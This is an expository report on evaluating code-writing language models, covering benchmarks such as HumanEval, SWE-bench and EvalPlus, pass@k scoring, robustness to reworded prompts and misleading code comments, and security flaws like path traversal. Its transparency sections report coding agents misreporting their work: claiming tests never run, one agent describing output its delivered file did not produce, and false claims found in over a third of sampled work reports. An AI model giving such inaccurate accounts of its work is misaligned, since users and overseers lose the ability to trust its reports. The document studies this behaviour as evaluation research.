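# Testing code models for robustness, transparency and security

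## What code benchmarks measure and what passing tests leaves out

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models that write software. Each task consists of a prompt, usually a short description in English with the first line of a function, and a set of tests. The model writes a program from the prompt, and a script runs the program on the test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The model passes a task only if every output matches, and its score is the share of tasks it passes. Most benchmarks hide the tests from the model until it has answered.

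Researchers run generated code because comparing its text with a reference solution is a poor way to tell whether it works. Two programs can look nothing alike and do the same job, while a single wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored many generated programs with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, and found that correct and incorrect programs got much the same scores.

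### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

The same paper introduced HumanEval, which became the standard early benchmark. It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The prompt gives the function's first line and its docstring, the comment that explains what the function should do. The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because its models had trained on much of the code on GitHub, where solutions to older problem collections were already public. Codex, a GPT model with further training on GitHub code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one passing program for 70.2%.

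That spread is why published scores carry a number k. The score pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k programs per task and looking for a pass gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c programs that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

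for each task, then averaged over tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

If a task has n = 10 programs and c = 3 of them pass, the fraction of all-failing groups for k = 1 is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups are all-failing, a fraction of about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased and gives too low a result on average.

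A pass@5 of 0.92 can overstate how useful a model is, because the user has to know which of the five programs works. That requires an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is right or wrong. On a benchmark, the tests are the oracle. Someone who accepts the first suggestion in a code editor has no such help, so pass@1 is closer to their experience.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month after HumanEval. Crowd workers wrote its 974 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and three tests. The prompt shows all three tests, so a model could write a program that merely returns the three expected answers. The Google team checked for this with extra tests that the model had not seen, and found that solutions that passed the original tests usually passed these too. The wording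 of the problems mattered more. Some were ambiguous (one asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle"), and the team edited or discarded many of them. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the same model scored 63% with the original wording and 79% with the edited wording.

Later benchmarks moved from single functions to whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 changes that programmers had submitted to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, modified the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines, and it must produce a patch. The patch must make the failing tests pass, and it must also pass further tests,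 a median of 51 per task, which check that it hasn't broken what already worked. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the patch meets both conditions.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench, using a few files that a search program had selected. Today these tasks usually go to a coding agent, a model that works in steps, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version. OpenAI had already stopped using that version because of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in training data.

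### A pass is only as strong as the tests

One HumanEval problem calls for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements, but its last line converted them to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. On the short lists in the original tests, the elements happened to come out sorted anyway, so the incorrect program passed.

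Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus to find such cases. For each HumanEval task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and had it propose about 30 difficult inputs. A second program then altered those inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the reference solution on every input and treats its output as correct, so nobody had to work out the answers by hand. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. EvalPlus also extended MBPP, raising the average from three tests per task to 105, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses both sets.

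Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models, by as much as 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100 in relative terms. GPT-4's pass@1 score, for example, fell from 88.4 to 76.2, which is 12.2 points or 13.8%. The models' ranking also changed.

| Model, one attempt per task | Original tests | EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

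WizardCoder's new lead over ChatGPT is negligible, at two of 164 tasks. Phind now leads ChatGPT by six, after trailing by three. The general fall in scores is much firmer evidence than any single swap in the ranking.

Liu and colleagues also found 18 faulty reference solutions, 11% of the benchmark. One was meant to recognise valid dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999, so a correct program's output would not have matched the official answer. The researchers rewrote all the references before using them, because their method copies any mistake in a reference into the tests.

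More tests of this kind still only show that a program gives the right output on valid inputs. EvalPlus discards inputs that break a task's stated conditions, such as a negative number where the problem assumes a positive one. This is reasonable for measuring correctness, but attackers can send invalid inputs, and a user's trust in a program also depends on things that no input can reveal.

### One function, three failures

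Suppose a task calls for a function that saves an uploaded file to a folder, given the folder, the file name and the contents. The tests save a short text, a picture and an empty file, and read each one back. A model writes a few lines that join the folder and file name into a path and write the contents there. The code passes every test, so a typical benchmark records a success.

Now another user words the same request differently, asking the model to "store what the user sends us in the uploads directory". This time the program treats every file as text and fails on the picture. Robustness is how well a model keeps producing correct results when its input changes slightly but keeps the same meaning. This definition follows Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), who note in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* that users differ in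 coding style and level of English. A model that depends on exact phrasing serves some of these users worse than others, and a benchmark with one phrasing per task cannot reveal this difference.

However, one failure after one rewording is weak evidence that the rewording caused it. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023) note in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* that small changes in a prompt can lead to very different outputs, but an identical prompt can also produce different answers from one run to the next. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will give one pass and one failure in 42% of pairs of attempts, even if the prompt stays the same. To attribute a failure to the wording, a tester needs repeated samples for both versions.

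The original program, which passed, has a different defect. It doesn't check the file name. An attacker can supply a name that leads up and out of the folder, and the function will write wherever the name points, possibly over a file that the rest of the system depends on. Security, as a benchmark dimension, is the degree to which generated code is free of flaws that an attacker could exploit. This flaw, called path traversal, is old and common. MITRE's reference entry for it, *CWE-22*, includes an upload function with the same mistake among its examples, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth. The three tests miss it because they use only harmless file names.

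Finally, the model may say it has tested the function on text files and pictures when it has run nothing. This is a failure of transparency, the degree to which a user can rely on a model's account of its code and its work. The claim would be false even if the function were perfect. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

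This report covers robustness, transparency and security. The 2023 survey by Yang, Sun and colleagues also covers privacy, efficiency and usability, and researchers disagree about what makes generated code trustworthy. Few studies measure several qualities at once. Of the 628 studies of ways to improve generated code that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality besides correctness and the one they set out to improve. Most of these studies therefore don't show whether fixing one of the upload function's failures would make another worse.

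### What can detect each failure

Rerunning the existing tests on programs written from a reworded request can catch the robustness failure. The transparency and security failures need different oracles (criteria for judging a result).

To test code for security, researchers need a common vocabulary of flaws. Most use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software or hardware flaw. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries, including path traversal, which is CWE-22. Each entry describes a kind of mistake rather than a bug in a particular product, so a benchmark can use its number for that mistake in any program.

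A static analyser looks for flaws by reading code without running it. It could trace the file name in the upload function from the incoming request to the line that writes the file, and warn if nothing along the way restricts it. MITRE rates automated analysis as highly effective against path traversal, though a tool may need tuning to ignore cases that only an administrator could exploit. A security test runs an attack against the finished program and checks whether it succeeds. Here it would call the upload function with a hostile file name and look for a new file outside the folder. The analyser can inspect code that nobody has managed to run. The security test gives direct evidence of harm, but only for the attacks its designers included.

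Testing the function cannot expose the false statement about testing, because the error is in the report. The checker has to compare the report with a record of what the agent did. A script can easily count commands and opened files, but deciding what a paragraph of English claims is harder, so benchmark builders often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents a set of files to review, and a script used the record to list the files each agent had accessed. Claude Opus 4.8 then received that list with the agent's final report and judged whether the report claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or did not mention it.

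## Robustness to changes in the prompt

To test robustness, a researcher can alter a task's prompt, have the model write the program again, and check the result with the task's existing tests. The hard parts are altering the prompt without changing the task, and combining the results from many altered versions into a score. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind for code generation. The models it tested are long obsolete, but later studies reuse many of its ways of altering prompts.

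### How ReCode alters a prompt

The Amazon team applied perturbations to the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, making small changes that should preserve the meaning of a prompt or program. The paper reports over 30 perturbations but describes 28, in four groups.

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | The description in English | "at least" becomes "ar leasy" |
| Function name | The name of the function to write | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
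| Syntax | The structure of a half-written function | A `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop |
| Format | The layout of a half-written function | Tabs replace the spaces that indent each line |

The ten docstring changes include typing errors, random capitals, stray spaces, synonyms, changes of tense and back-translation, in which software translates the text into German and back. Names of functions, variables and types in the docstring stay unchanged, because garbling them would produce requests that no programmer would write.

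The changes in the syntax and format groups apply to code, so Wang and colleagues added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt and had the model finish it. This makes the tasks easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model in the study, solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the description alone and 54.9% when it started with half the solution. Scores for these two groups therefore have a separate, higher baseline.

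ReCode makes fixed or random changes to prompts, and does not search for the wording that hurts a particular model most, as an attacker would. Replacing spaces with tabs, for example, always gives the same result, while typing errors are random, with a 5% probability for each character. For random changes, ReCode makes five versions of every prompt. The models use greedy decoding, which means that they always choose the most probable next piece of text. Identical prompts therefore give identical programs, so any difference in the result must come from the prompt.

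Small changes to a prompt can make a code model fail. One task calls for a function that removes the lowercase letters from a string. CodeGen-16B-mono solved it when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but when the name was `removeLowercase`, the model wrote a function that converts the whole string to lowercase. In another task, adding an empty line at the end of the half-written code made the same model leave out a branch that the function needed.

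### Three scores from the same results

Robust Pass adapts pass@k to several versions of a prompt. The model writes n programs for each of the s versions of a task. Round i counts as a success only if the i-th program for every version passes the tests. If r of the n rounds succeed, then

Robust Pass = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

for that task, and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With greedy decoding, n and k are both 1, and Robust Pass is simply the share of tasks that the model solves in every altered version.

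Robust Drop expresses the loss as a fraction of the ordinary score:

Robust Drop = (pass@k − Robust Pass) / pass@k

Robust Relative counts changes in both directions. A task is a loss if the model solves the original and fails at least one altered version. It is a gain if the model fails the original and solves at least one altered version. For one program per prompt and N tasks,

Robust Relative = (losses + gains) / N

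A low value is good for both Robust Drop and Robust Relative.

On the HumanEval docstrings, CodeGen-16B-mono's ordinary score is 0.305, or 50 of the 164 tasks. Its Robust Pass is 0.128, or 21 tasks, so its Robust Drop is (0.305 − 0.128) / 0.305, or 58%. Robust Relative is 35.4%, so the outcome changed for 58 tasks. In at least 29 of these, the model solved the task with the original wording but failed with at least one altered wording. In the others, up to 29, it failed with the original wording but solved the task with at least one altered wording.

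Gains can conceal instability by offsetting losses. When Wang and colleagues put the docstrings into the past tense, CodeGen-16B-mono still solved 50 tasks, so its Robust Drop was zero. But it had lost six of its original successes and gained six others. Robust Relative counts both kinds of change, so it was 7.3%, or 12 tasks.

The three scores can disagree about which model is best. Each of these models leads the nine in the study on one of them:

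| Model, HumanEval docstrings | Ordinary score | Robust Pass (high is good) | Robust Drop (low is good) | Robust Relative (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 0.305 | **0.128** | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 0.232 | 0.122 | **47.4%** | 20.7% |
| GPT-J | 0.122 | 0.037 | 70.0% | **11.0%** |

GPT-J looks the most stable by Robust Relative because it fails most tasks however they are worded. It solves only 20 of the tasks as originally worded, so it has few successes to lose. A model that never wrote a working program would get a perfect Robust Relative score of zero. Robust Pass favors capable models, which can lead on it while losing more than half of their successes. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics. None of them means much without the model's ordinary score.

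### Worst-case and average scores

Suppose a model passes each altered version of a task with probability 0.95, and its failures are independent. It passes both of two versions with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and all of five versions with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. As versions are added, the average score stays at 0.95, but the worst-case score falls because each new version is another chance to fail.

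ReCode's docstring score is far stricter than this, because a task counts as solved only if the model passes all 38 versions of its docstring. Seven of the ten changes are random and have five versions each. Back-translation and the two changes of tense are deterministic, so they have one version each. If failures were independent, a model that passed 95% of versions would score 0.95³⁸, or about 0.14.

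A model will fail many versions of a hard task and few versions of an easy one, so worst-case scores fall more slowly as versions are added than they would if failures were independent. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of versions from one to ten, the measured drop still kept growing, most of all for docstrings and syntax, where there are more ways to vary a prompt. They settled on five as a compromise, because the amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of versions.

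Two models with the same average can get different worst-case scores. One might fail a random 5% of all task versions, while another fails every version of 5% of the tasks and passes everything else. Both average 0.95, but with five versions per task, the first scores about 0.77 in the worst case and the second scores 0.95. The average is the better estimate of how often a user with an arbitrary phrasing gets working code. The worst-case score is the share of tasks the model solves under every phrasing tested. Worst-case scores from benchmarks with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

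A worst-case score for a whole group of changes can also hide which change lowered it. Syntax changes caused the largest average drops in ReCode, 73% on HumanEval and 93% on MBPP, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had a poor grasp of syntax. But nearly all of this drop comes from one of the six syntax changes, which inserts dead code (statements that can never run, such as the body of a loop with zero repetitions). For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, dead code alone reduces the score from 0.549 to 0.159, and requiring success on the other five changes as well reduces it no further. None of those five alone takes the score below 0.470. The effects of docstring changes are more evenly spread. Random capitals and stray spaces each reduce the model's successes by 42%, typing errors by 38% and back-translation by 20%.

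### Whether the meaning survives

Testing robustness this way assumes that the altered prompt still describes the same program. Wang and colleagues had software engineers who knew Python rate samples of the prompts, with five raters for each prompt. On a scale from 0 (unnatural) to 1 (natural), the original prompts averaged 0.92, while the altered ones averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. The altered prompts scored lower mainly because of typing errors and odd capitalization. The engineers also compared 150 altered prompts with their originals. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five raters judged that the meaning was exactly the same.

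In the remaining tenth, some of the apparent fragility may come from the altered prompt rather than the model. One MBPP task is to find all the words in a string that have at least four characters. Random synonym substitution changes this to words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", but the tests still check for the original function. A model that infers the intended meaning will pass, while one that takes the new text literally may fail.

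Worst-case scoring magnifies this problem. If one version in ten has changed its meaning, and these versions are scattered at random, about 41% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁵) would have at least one doubtful version among their five, and failing a single version is enough to fail the task. The true effect is probably smaller, because raters could mark a meaning as only slightly changed, and the function's name and the worked examples in the prompt often make the intention clear. The risk also depends on the type of change, since a random synonym can easily alter a request but an extra blank line cannot. Even so, a perfect programmer would probably score below 100% on the altered docstrings, and ReCode doesn't establish how far below. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the size of any one model's drop, because all the models face the same faulty prompts.

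### Newer models on noisy prompts

The best model in ReCode solved fewer than a third of the HumanEval tasks. Models from 2025 solve nearly all of them and cope much better with altered wording, but they still make errors that they would not make on an unaltered prompt. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on HumanEval, altering each prompt in three ways: keyboard typing errors, synonyms, and a full paraphrase by another language model. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

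| Model | Clean | Typing errors | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

GPT-5 lost 16 tasks to typing errors, which is too many to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 lost five tasks to typing errors, one to synonyms and six to paraphrases. Differences of one or two tasks, like GPT-5's loss on paraphrases, are too small to support any conclusion.

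Each task has only one altered version of each kind, so these numbers are not worst-case scores. If GPT-5 were tested on five sets of typing errors and failed the same tasks every time, it would solve about 88% of tasks under all five. If its failures were independent, it would solve only 0.878⁵, or 52%. ReCode's 58% drop is based on 38 versions, so comparing it with these numbers does not show how much models have improved.

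The noise was also heavy, with typing errors averaging 13% of the prompt's length and affecting about a third of its words. To check that the meaning survived, Yang and colleagues used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, and compared the lists for each original prompt and its altered version. The average similarity was 0.93 for typing errors and 0.96 for synonyms. This is weaker evidence than ReCode's human raters provide, because two prompts can be very similar overall but differ in the one word that decides what the program should do.

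Models can fail on a noisy prompt even when they interpret it correctly. In tests with HumanEval, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that models copied damaged words from the prompt into their code. In one case, a stray space had split the word "number", and the program contained the expression `numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic was right, but Python cannot run the expression. A user would probably fix this error quickly but might not notice a program that solves the wrong problem.

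In Yang and colleagues' tests of open models, paraphrasing the HumanEval prompts lowered the scores of four Qwen models by 22 to 25 points, far more than typing errors did. Three of the four, with clean scores of 91.5, 92.7 and 94.5, all fell to exactly 69.5. On MBPP, paraphrases lowered the same three models' scores by no more than three points. A fault in some of the paraphrased prompts, or in the way the testers extracted code from the answers, would explain this pattern better than a real weakness that happened to bring all three models to the same score, although GPT-5-Codex's score did not fall on paraphrases. Until someone explains the pattern, the drop on HumanEval is poor evidence that these models cannot handle paraphrased prompts.

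### Reasoning before coding

A model that first works out what the user wants might be harder to mislead with odd wording. One way to test this is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had models solve the same tasks both by writing only code and by writing pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) before the code. They changed the docstrings in seven ways, most of them familiar from ReCode, and left the function's first line unchanged.

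The robustness comparison covers two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 210 difficult Python problems and 298 tasks closer to everyday programming. For each change, Liu and colleagues computed the relative degradation, (clean score − altered score) / clean score. This has the same form as Robust Drop but does not require success on every version. They then averaged its absolute value, so that improvements and losses both count as instability. Four of the seven changes show the pattern best:

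| Change to the docstring | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms replace words | 16.3% | 6.4–8.0% |
| Back-translation | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Wrong letters in several words | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Grammatical endings change ("returns" becomes "returned") | 10.1% | 22.1% |

(The paper misprints the figure for synonyms with pseudocode. The range in the table follows from its rank, sixth of seven.)

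Neither method was consistently more robust. Writing pseudocode seemed to help when a prompt was reworded but kept its meaning, and to hurt when the prompt had broken spelling or grammar. Liu and colleagues suggest that broken grammar disrupts the chain of reasoning itself. In one of their examples, a change as trivial as random capitals in a scheduling problem led Qwen to switch from a priority queue (a list that always yields the most urgent item) to simulating the schedule step by step.

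However, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. When DeepSeek wrote only code, it solved 22 of the everyday tasks (7.4%) with one attempt, so gaining or losing two tasks changes its score by a relative 9%. The models also sampled their answers at random, so scores would vary even if every prompt stayed the same, and the average would be above zero because it uses absolute values, which cannot cancel out. The data support the conclusion that reasoning aloud does not generally protect against noise, but they are too weak to establish that changing a verb ending does more harm than a misspelling.

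A simpler remedy, warning in the prompt that the description might contain errors, made both methods more stable. But the warning also raised Qwen's score on unaltered problems, from 26.2% to 32.4% with code only, so it did more than reduce the effect of noise. The study tested two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, only on clean prompts, where writing pseudocode first lowered their scores.

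### The smallest change that causes failure

The tests so far apply a fixed amount of noise and count the failures. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) instead propose finding the smallest change in a description that makes the model fail, and using its size as the score. Researchers have long measured the robustness of image classifiers this way, by looking for the smallest change in the pixels that alters the answer.

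For a task description t, the distance to failure is

Δ(t) = the smallest d(x, t) among all rewordings x on which the model fails

where d measures how different two texts are. With images, the last harmless change and the first harmful one lie next to each other, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Text changes in jumps, a word at a time, so there may be a gap between them. The method, called scenario domain analysis, therefore records both distances and averages each over all the tasks.

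To find rewordings that change how the model's code behaves, a search tool replaces up to five words of the task description with words that appear in similar contexts, according to a standard table of word similarities. This gives about 236 rewordings per task. The tool submits them to the model one by one, starting with the closest to the original. After each answer, it generates tests to check whether the new code behaves like the code the model wrote from the original description. It stops at the first difference in behavior and needs only 14 to 15 queries per task on average.

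Paul and colleagues used it to test four models, Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon, on 900 Java tasks. The models typically first failed after two or three words were replaced, in descriptions that averaged 17 words for textbook tasks and 25 for real ones. They failed sooner on more complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading, where several parts of a program run at once. All four models were several generations old by November 2026, when the researchers last revised the paper, so the figure of two or three words can't be assumed to hold for current models.

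Even with newer models, the method would have difficulties, because words that appear in similar contexts need not be synonyms. One description asks for a program that replaces a specified character with another, and one rewording asks for a program that replaces "a specified protagonist while another character". Paul and colleagues deliberately keep such versions because users also choose wrong words and a robust model should cope. But few users would make this mistake, and a model that fails here has arguably received a different request. The measured distance may therefore reflect flaws in the word table more than the model's robustness.

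The search can end by chance too. A model that failed 7% of rewordings at any distance would also reach its first failure after about 15 queries on average. To show that distance matters, a tester would have to check that failures become more common farther from the original prompt, and repeat the query at the point of failure. The ranking also depends on the distance measure. Only one of the ten measures that Paul and colleagues tried showed a statistically significant difference between Gemini Pro 1.0 and each of the other three models.

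### Requests to coding agents

Most of these experiments use short, self-contained functions. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) instead studied requests to coding agents that repair whole repositories. They separated the wording of a request from the information it contains, which other tests often mix. They began with 718 requests that real users had typed to coding agents. In 88% of these, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the tasks in two versions of SWE-bench. The tone was casual in 87% of the users' requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark's descriptions.

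The team then took 381 SWE-bench tasks and used a language model to sort each description into parts, such as the problem, the behaviour the user wants, the steps to reproduce the bug and the software environment. They could rewrite a description in a casual style without removing anything, or remove one part at a time. They kept the hidden tests the same, and each model attempted every task three times.

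Casual wording alone made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, which covered four models on both bug fixes and requests for new features. For bug fixes, the average effect was 0.0 points. For new features it was −1.8 points, so a small effect remains possible. This is compatible with the losses from typing errors on HumanEval, because the casual versions preserved file names, error messages and code exactly.

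Missing information did far more damage. When a bug report no longer described the desired behaviour, the resolve rate fell by 8.0 points on average, a significant drop for all four models. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and other details together lowered it by only 1.8 points. By the usual definition, such omissions are not perturbations, because a request without the desired behaviour specifies less than the original, and an agent that guesses wrong may still have understood what it was given. But only 5% of real users gave the most valuable information, which was the desired behaviour for a bug or the reason for wanting a new feature, so omissions probably matter more in practice than phrasing.

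When Kim and colleagues matched the benchmark to real requests in both style and content, all seven models they tested resolved fewer tasks, by 6.4 points on average. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. The seven did not include the strongest models of the time. A human programmer would usually ask the user to clarify a vague request, but the agents could not.

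Model rankings are steadier when the altered tasks keep their full meaning. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compared original and altered SWE-bench tasks across 16 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. In 13 of these combinations, agents resolved fewer altered tasks than original ones. But the models kept the same order in three of the four rankings, and in the fourth only two models that had been 0.2 points apart changed places. Rankings alone would therefore not reveal the drop in scores.

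## Robustness to rewritten code and misleading comments

Another kind of robustness test keeps the request the same and changes the code the model reads. The tester shows the model a finished program and asks what the program returns for a given input, or asks for a translation into another programming language. The tester then rewrites the program without changing what it does, and asks again. A model that follows the program's logic should do equally well both times.

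Predicting a program's output is a convenient test because running the program gives the right answer. Testers can also check whether a rewrite preserved the program's meaning by running the new version and comparing the outputs. ReCode needed human raters for this check.

### Four ways to rewrite a program

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a set of rewrites that later work has adopted. They applied the rewrites to 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 are about short programs written by a language model, taken from the output-prediction benchmark CRUXEval, and 479 are about solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode.

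The following function, made up for illustration, counts the words in a list that have more than three letters. For the list `["cat", "horse", "goat"]` it returns 2.

```python
def count_long(words):
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > 3:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A structural rewrite replaces the names with generic ones, makes the conditions more complicated and inserts dead code:

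```python
def f(Var_1):
    Var_2 = 0
    while False:
        Var_4 = Var_1
    for Var_3 in Var_1:
        if (len(Var_3) > 3) == (Var_1 == Var_1):
            Var_2 += 1
    return Var_2
```

The `while False` loop never runs, and `Var_1 == Var_1` is always true, so the function still returns 2. The other three rewrites leave the logic alone and add false text:

| Rewrite | What it might add to the example |
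|---|---|
| False comments | `# This loop has no effect on the result` |
| False print statements | `print("The result is zero for every list")` |
| Plausible wrong hint | `# The return value is 3` |

GPT-4o wrote generic comments and print statements, and the researchers picked up to 20 for each type of code statement, such as a loop or an assignment. The hint is specific to each question, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer and changed it to a believable wrong one.

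Of the single structural changes, dead code lowered scores the most, as it had in ReCode. The average drop across 17 models was 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 for renaming and 1.6 for complicated conditions. All three together lowered scores by 14.0 points. Renaming had a much larger effect on the LeetCode programs (8.2 points) than on those in CRUXEval (2.4), where every function already has the uninformative name `f`. The models had evidently been using meaningful names as clues.

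### Results with and without reasoning

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same four rewrites to problems from two other programming sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Of the 16 models tested, seven reasoned at length before answering and nine answered directly. The paper reports each change in score as a percentage of the clean score. The table shows results for seven of the 16 models and the average for all 16.

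| Model | Clean score | Structure | False comments | False prints | Wrong hint | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99.5 | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 98.6 | −4.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −3.4% | −4.0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 99.0 | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% | −5.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 97.6 | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% | −12.3% |
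| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (direct) | 85.6 | −7.9% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −3.9% | −6.7% |
| GPT-4o (direct) | 73.1 | −12.5% | −21.1% | −28.3% | −21.1% | −20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (direct) | 63.5 | −18.9% | −25.0% | −37.1% | −42.4% | −30.9% |
| All 16 models | 81.5 | −9.5% | −16.0% | −16.5% | −14.4% | −14.1% |

The overall drop was 14.1%, but few models were close to that figure. The seven reasoning models lost 4.6% on average, and the other nine lost 21.5%. GPT-5's gains and losses were each about one problem out of roughly 200. It solved nearly every problem to begin with, so harder programs might reveal a weakness that these could not.

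Qwen3-235B had the strangest result. False comments reduced its score from 97.6 to about 71, although it performed well on the structural rewrite. The same kind of comments reduced the much smaller Qwen3-32B's score by only 4.9%. Qwen3-235B's loss is far too large to be noise, and Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

The paper also gives two different figures for the average effect of comments. Its text reports a drop of 20.0%, the largest of the four, while its table reports 16.0%, slightly less than for print statements. The 16 individual results average 16.0%, so the table is probably right.

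Comparing the two groups of models does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models are also mostly newer and more capable. Lam and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by having the same 17 models answer both directly and step by step:

| Rewrite | Average drop, direct answer | Average drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
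| False prints | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Working through the code line by line helped models with every rewrite, most of all with the hint. It helped least with print statements, because the model also writes down each message the program prints. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, correctly worked out a list of counts but then answered with an empty list, as one of the printed messages had suggested.

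More reasoning did not always help. OpenAI's o3-mini solved nearly all the clean LeetCode questions at both its low and high reasoning settings, but the wrong hint lowered its score by 19.6 points at the low setting and 28.4 at the high one. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points but wrote nearly three times as much reasoning as it had on clean code. QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, lost 1.0 point, but it wrote over 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on four of the 479 questions. On one of these, it computed the right answer early, noted that the hint contradicted it, and rechecked its work repeatedly until it was producing only "Hmm".

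### A conflicting result for GPT-5.2

GPT-5's near-perfect result seems hard to reconcile with a later study of its successor. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on altered versions of CRUXEval. One experiment kept each program but gave it ten new inputs. A model that understands the program should handle these just as well, although they are not perturbations in the usual sense because the correct answer changes with the input. Two other experiments kept the input and rewrote the program. One changed its structure, for instance by swapping the two sides of a comparison or adding dead code, and the other gave its variables common but irrelevant names from real projects.

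| Model | Original | New inputs | Changed structure | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

(The original scores belong to the experiment with new inputs. Those for the other two differ by less than half a point.)

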